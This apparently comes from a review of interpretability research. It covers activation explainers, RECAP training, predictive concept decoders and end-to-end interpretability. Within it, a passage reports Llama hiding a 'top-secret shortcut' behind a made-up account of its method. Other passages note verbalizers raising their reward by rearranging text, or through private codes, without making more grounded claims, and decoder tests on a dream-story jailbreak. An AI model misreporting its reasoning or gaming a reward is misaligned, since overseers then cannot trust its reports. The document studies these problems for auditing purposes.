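Flow-NLA kept most of the useful information and made fewer unsupported claims, but most of its claims were still unsupported. It mainly kept accuracy from falling after the warm start. The theory also doesn't explain why the claims should be more accurate. The new reward still depends on the text only through the reconstructor, so a private code could score just as well. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new objective alone.

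### Training the model being explained

Dingeto concluded that changing the verbalizer was not enough. When he rewarded a verbalizer for grounded claims, the reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged sentences, and an independent test found no more grounded claims than before. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

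He therefore tried training the target model to make its activations easier to explain. The obvious method, pulling each activation towards its own reconstruction, destroyed information. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), where the first number represents a place and the second an object. If the explanation conveys only the place, the reconstruction is (2, 0). Pulling the activation towards it shrinks the second number to zero, so the reconstruction becomes perfect only because the activation no longer represents the object.

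This happened at every strength Dingeto tried. Newly trained classifiers couldn't recover the lost details either, so the details had not just moved elsewhere in the activation. The model's next-word predictions were no worse, so the usual training loss would not have revealed the damage.

The method that worked, called RECAP, trains simple predictors alongside the target model. Each predictor reads an activation and has to state a chosen fact about the text. Training minimises

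L_LM(θ) + w × L_φ(h(θ), y)

Here θ are the target model's weights and L_LM is its ordinary language-modelling loss. The second loss measures how badly the predictors, with weights φ, recover the chosen facts y from the activation h(θ), and w sets its importance. Because y comes from the text instead of from a reconstruction, the model can't lower this loss by erasing the facts from the activation.

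Dingeto first tested RECAP on template stories, where the chosen facts were details such as the name, place and object. Independent classifiers then recovered these facts every time. Language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats, which means that the models gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average. New NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs developed a private code.

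The next test used Pythia-160M. The chosen facts included whether particular common words had appeared in the recent text. The table shows how well new classifiers could detect those words (0.5 is chance).

| Words chosen | Added language-modelling loss (nats) | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

Any harm from using 64 words was too small to distinguish from zero. The run with 512 words did much more harm, but it also gave the predictors ten times as much weight. An earlier version with 512 words failed because the predictors could get a low loss by always predicting "absent". Giving more weight to the words that were present fixed this.

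The benefit only partly carried over to the explanations. With RECAP, 44% of the words a new NLA reported were correct, compared with 6% without it. A classifier set to find the same share of the words present gave correct answers about 80% of the time. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap. False words still helped reconstruction, so RECAP did not eliminate the problem here, although it had in the stories.

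Dingeto therefore recommends using the classifier to check the explanation. The classifier scored 0.96 at separating the NLA's true claims from its false ones with RECAP, and 0.82 without it. When he replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the classifier still scored 0.95 at detecting the false words with RECAP, but only 0.51 without it.

This protection covers only facts chosen before training. RECAP gave no advantage for the next 64 most common words. As with a concept bottleneck, someone must write the list, and auditors looking for an unexpected objective may not know what to put on it. RECAP also can't explain an existing model without retraining it. If later training omits the predictors, most of the benefit disappears within 250 steps, although using them on every tenth step preserves much of it.

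RECAP can make a model store a fact where a classifier can find it, but the model doesn't necessarily use that fact. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Answering questions about behaviour

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, replaced reconstruction with prediction. Their encoder turns activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into short lists of concepts, and a decoder uses the lists to answer questions about the model. Training has two stages:

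1. The target model reads 32 tokens of web text. At each of the last 16, the encoder keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. The decoder, an adapted copy of the target model, receives only these concepts and learns to predict the next 16 tokens of the text.
2. The researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. They take the correct answers from assumptions that the model reveals consistently in several replies.

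The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. People can trace the decoder's answers to the active concepts because the decoder has no access to the activations.

The researchers also tested the decoder on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. One jailbreak hid the request in a story about a dream. When asked what the model was thinking about, the decoder mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. But on another jailbreak, removing the limit on concepts more than tripled the decoder's success, so the list of concepts had left out relevant information.

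In another test, Llama received the answer to a maths question as a "top-secret shortcut". When Llama was asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, its answer tended to describe a made-up clever method. The decoder reported the shortcut far more often, but again the best version had no limit on concepts. The shortcut was also in the prompt, so the decoder could have succeeded by recovering the prompt's text.

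The comparison with SAEs was mixed. A decoder that used a fixed SAE in place of the trained encoder did poorly on questions about users. But when researchers injected a concept into Llama's activations, the SAE produced more directly relevant features than the trained encoder did. The trained encoder's concepts also stopped becoming more readable at around 100 million training tokens, and those of SAEs with 50 active entries became more readable than them.

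### What prediction checks and what it misses

Unlike reconstruction, prediction gives weight to whatever helps determine the later text or the answer, even if that accounts for little of the activation's variance. Prediction also penalises wrong answers directly.

In the first stage of training, the decoder learns to predict how a web page continues, which may differ from what Llama would write. The encoder can therefore do well by passing on facts about the passage, whether or not Llama uses them. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions, but the results were slightly worse.

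A good prediction doesn't guarantee readable concepts either. As with an SAE, the labels come from a separate process after training and have no effect on the answers. In one example, the concepts that helped the decoder identify a user as male had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", so a reader would have to guess the connection.

Answers about a model's reasons are even harder to check. Llama usually says it refuses harmful requests to keep people safe. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts. Huang and colleagues regard this as independent support, because the labels and the answers came from different processes. But a request for help robbing a bank might activate a legal concept because it describes a crime.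 This shows that the decoder had some basis for its answer, but not that fear of liability caused the refusal.

There was better evidence for an explanation of a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error, so in this case an intervention supported the explanation.

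### The case for end-to-end training

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt, who helped develop the concept decoders, argues more broadly for training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a network's internal structure, such as predicting the effect of an intervention, and then making that knowledge accessible to people. Such an assistant should improve with more data and computing power. Some researchers instead try to understand a network completely from its smallest parts, which Steinhardt considers indirect and perhaps impossible. Others concentrate on measurable safety tasks, which he thinks gives too little weight to how networks combine simple parts into complex ones.

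On this view, sparse concepts are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the network's true features. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding an assistant for how well people perform with its explanations, using a language model in place of the people. Unlike a reconstruction score, this reward would depend on what a reader learns, but only to the extent that the language model resembles a human reader.

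The argument depends heavily on the choice of task. If an assistant can succeed by recovering the prompt, its success shows little about the network's internal structure. Predicting the effects of interventions is a stronger test than predicting web text, but the study by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that current methods may add little to what can be learned from a transcript. One reader of Steinhardt's post proposed stress-testing assistants on prompts unlike those used in training, to help show whether they had learned something general.

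Decoders that answer questions can also fill gaps with their own knowledge. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three such decoders on activations from short medical summaries. The decoders invented a patient's name 87–99% of the time. When a decoder gives a wrong name, nobody can tell whether the activation lacked the correct one or the decoder failed to use it.

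Zhao and colleagues therefore split the task in two. One model reconstructs the original text from the activation without seeing the question, and another answers using only that text. They trained the first model to prefer reconstructions that preserved the main idea, the details, and the names and numbers. It invented names only 10% of the time, but most of that improvement came from leaving names out, and it gave the correct name only 3% of the time. Its accuracy about the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70% during this training, no better than answering without any information about the patient. The method also only aims to recover the source text, so an auditor who has the transcript would learn nothing new even from a perfect result.
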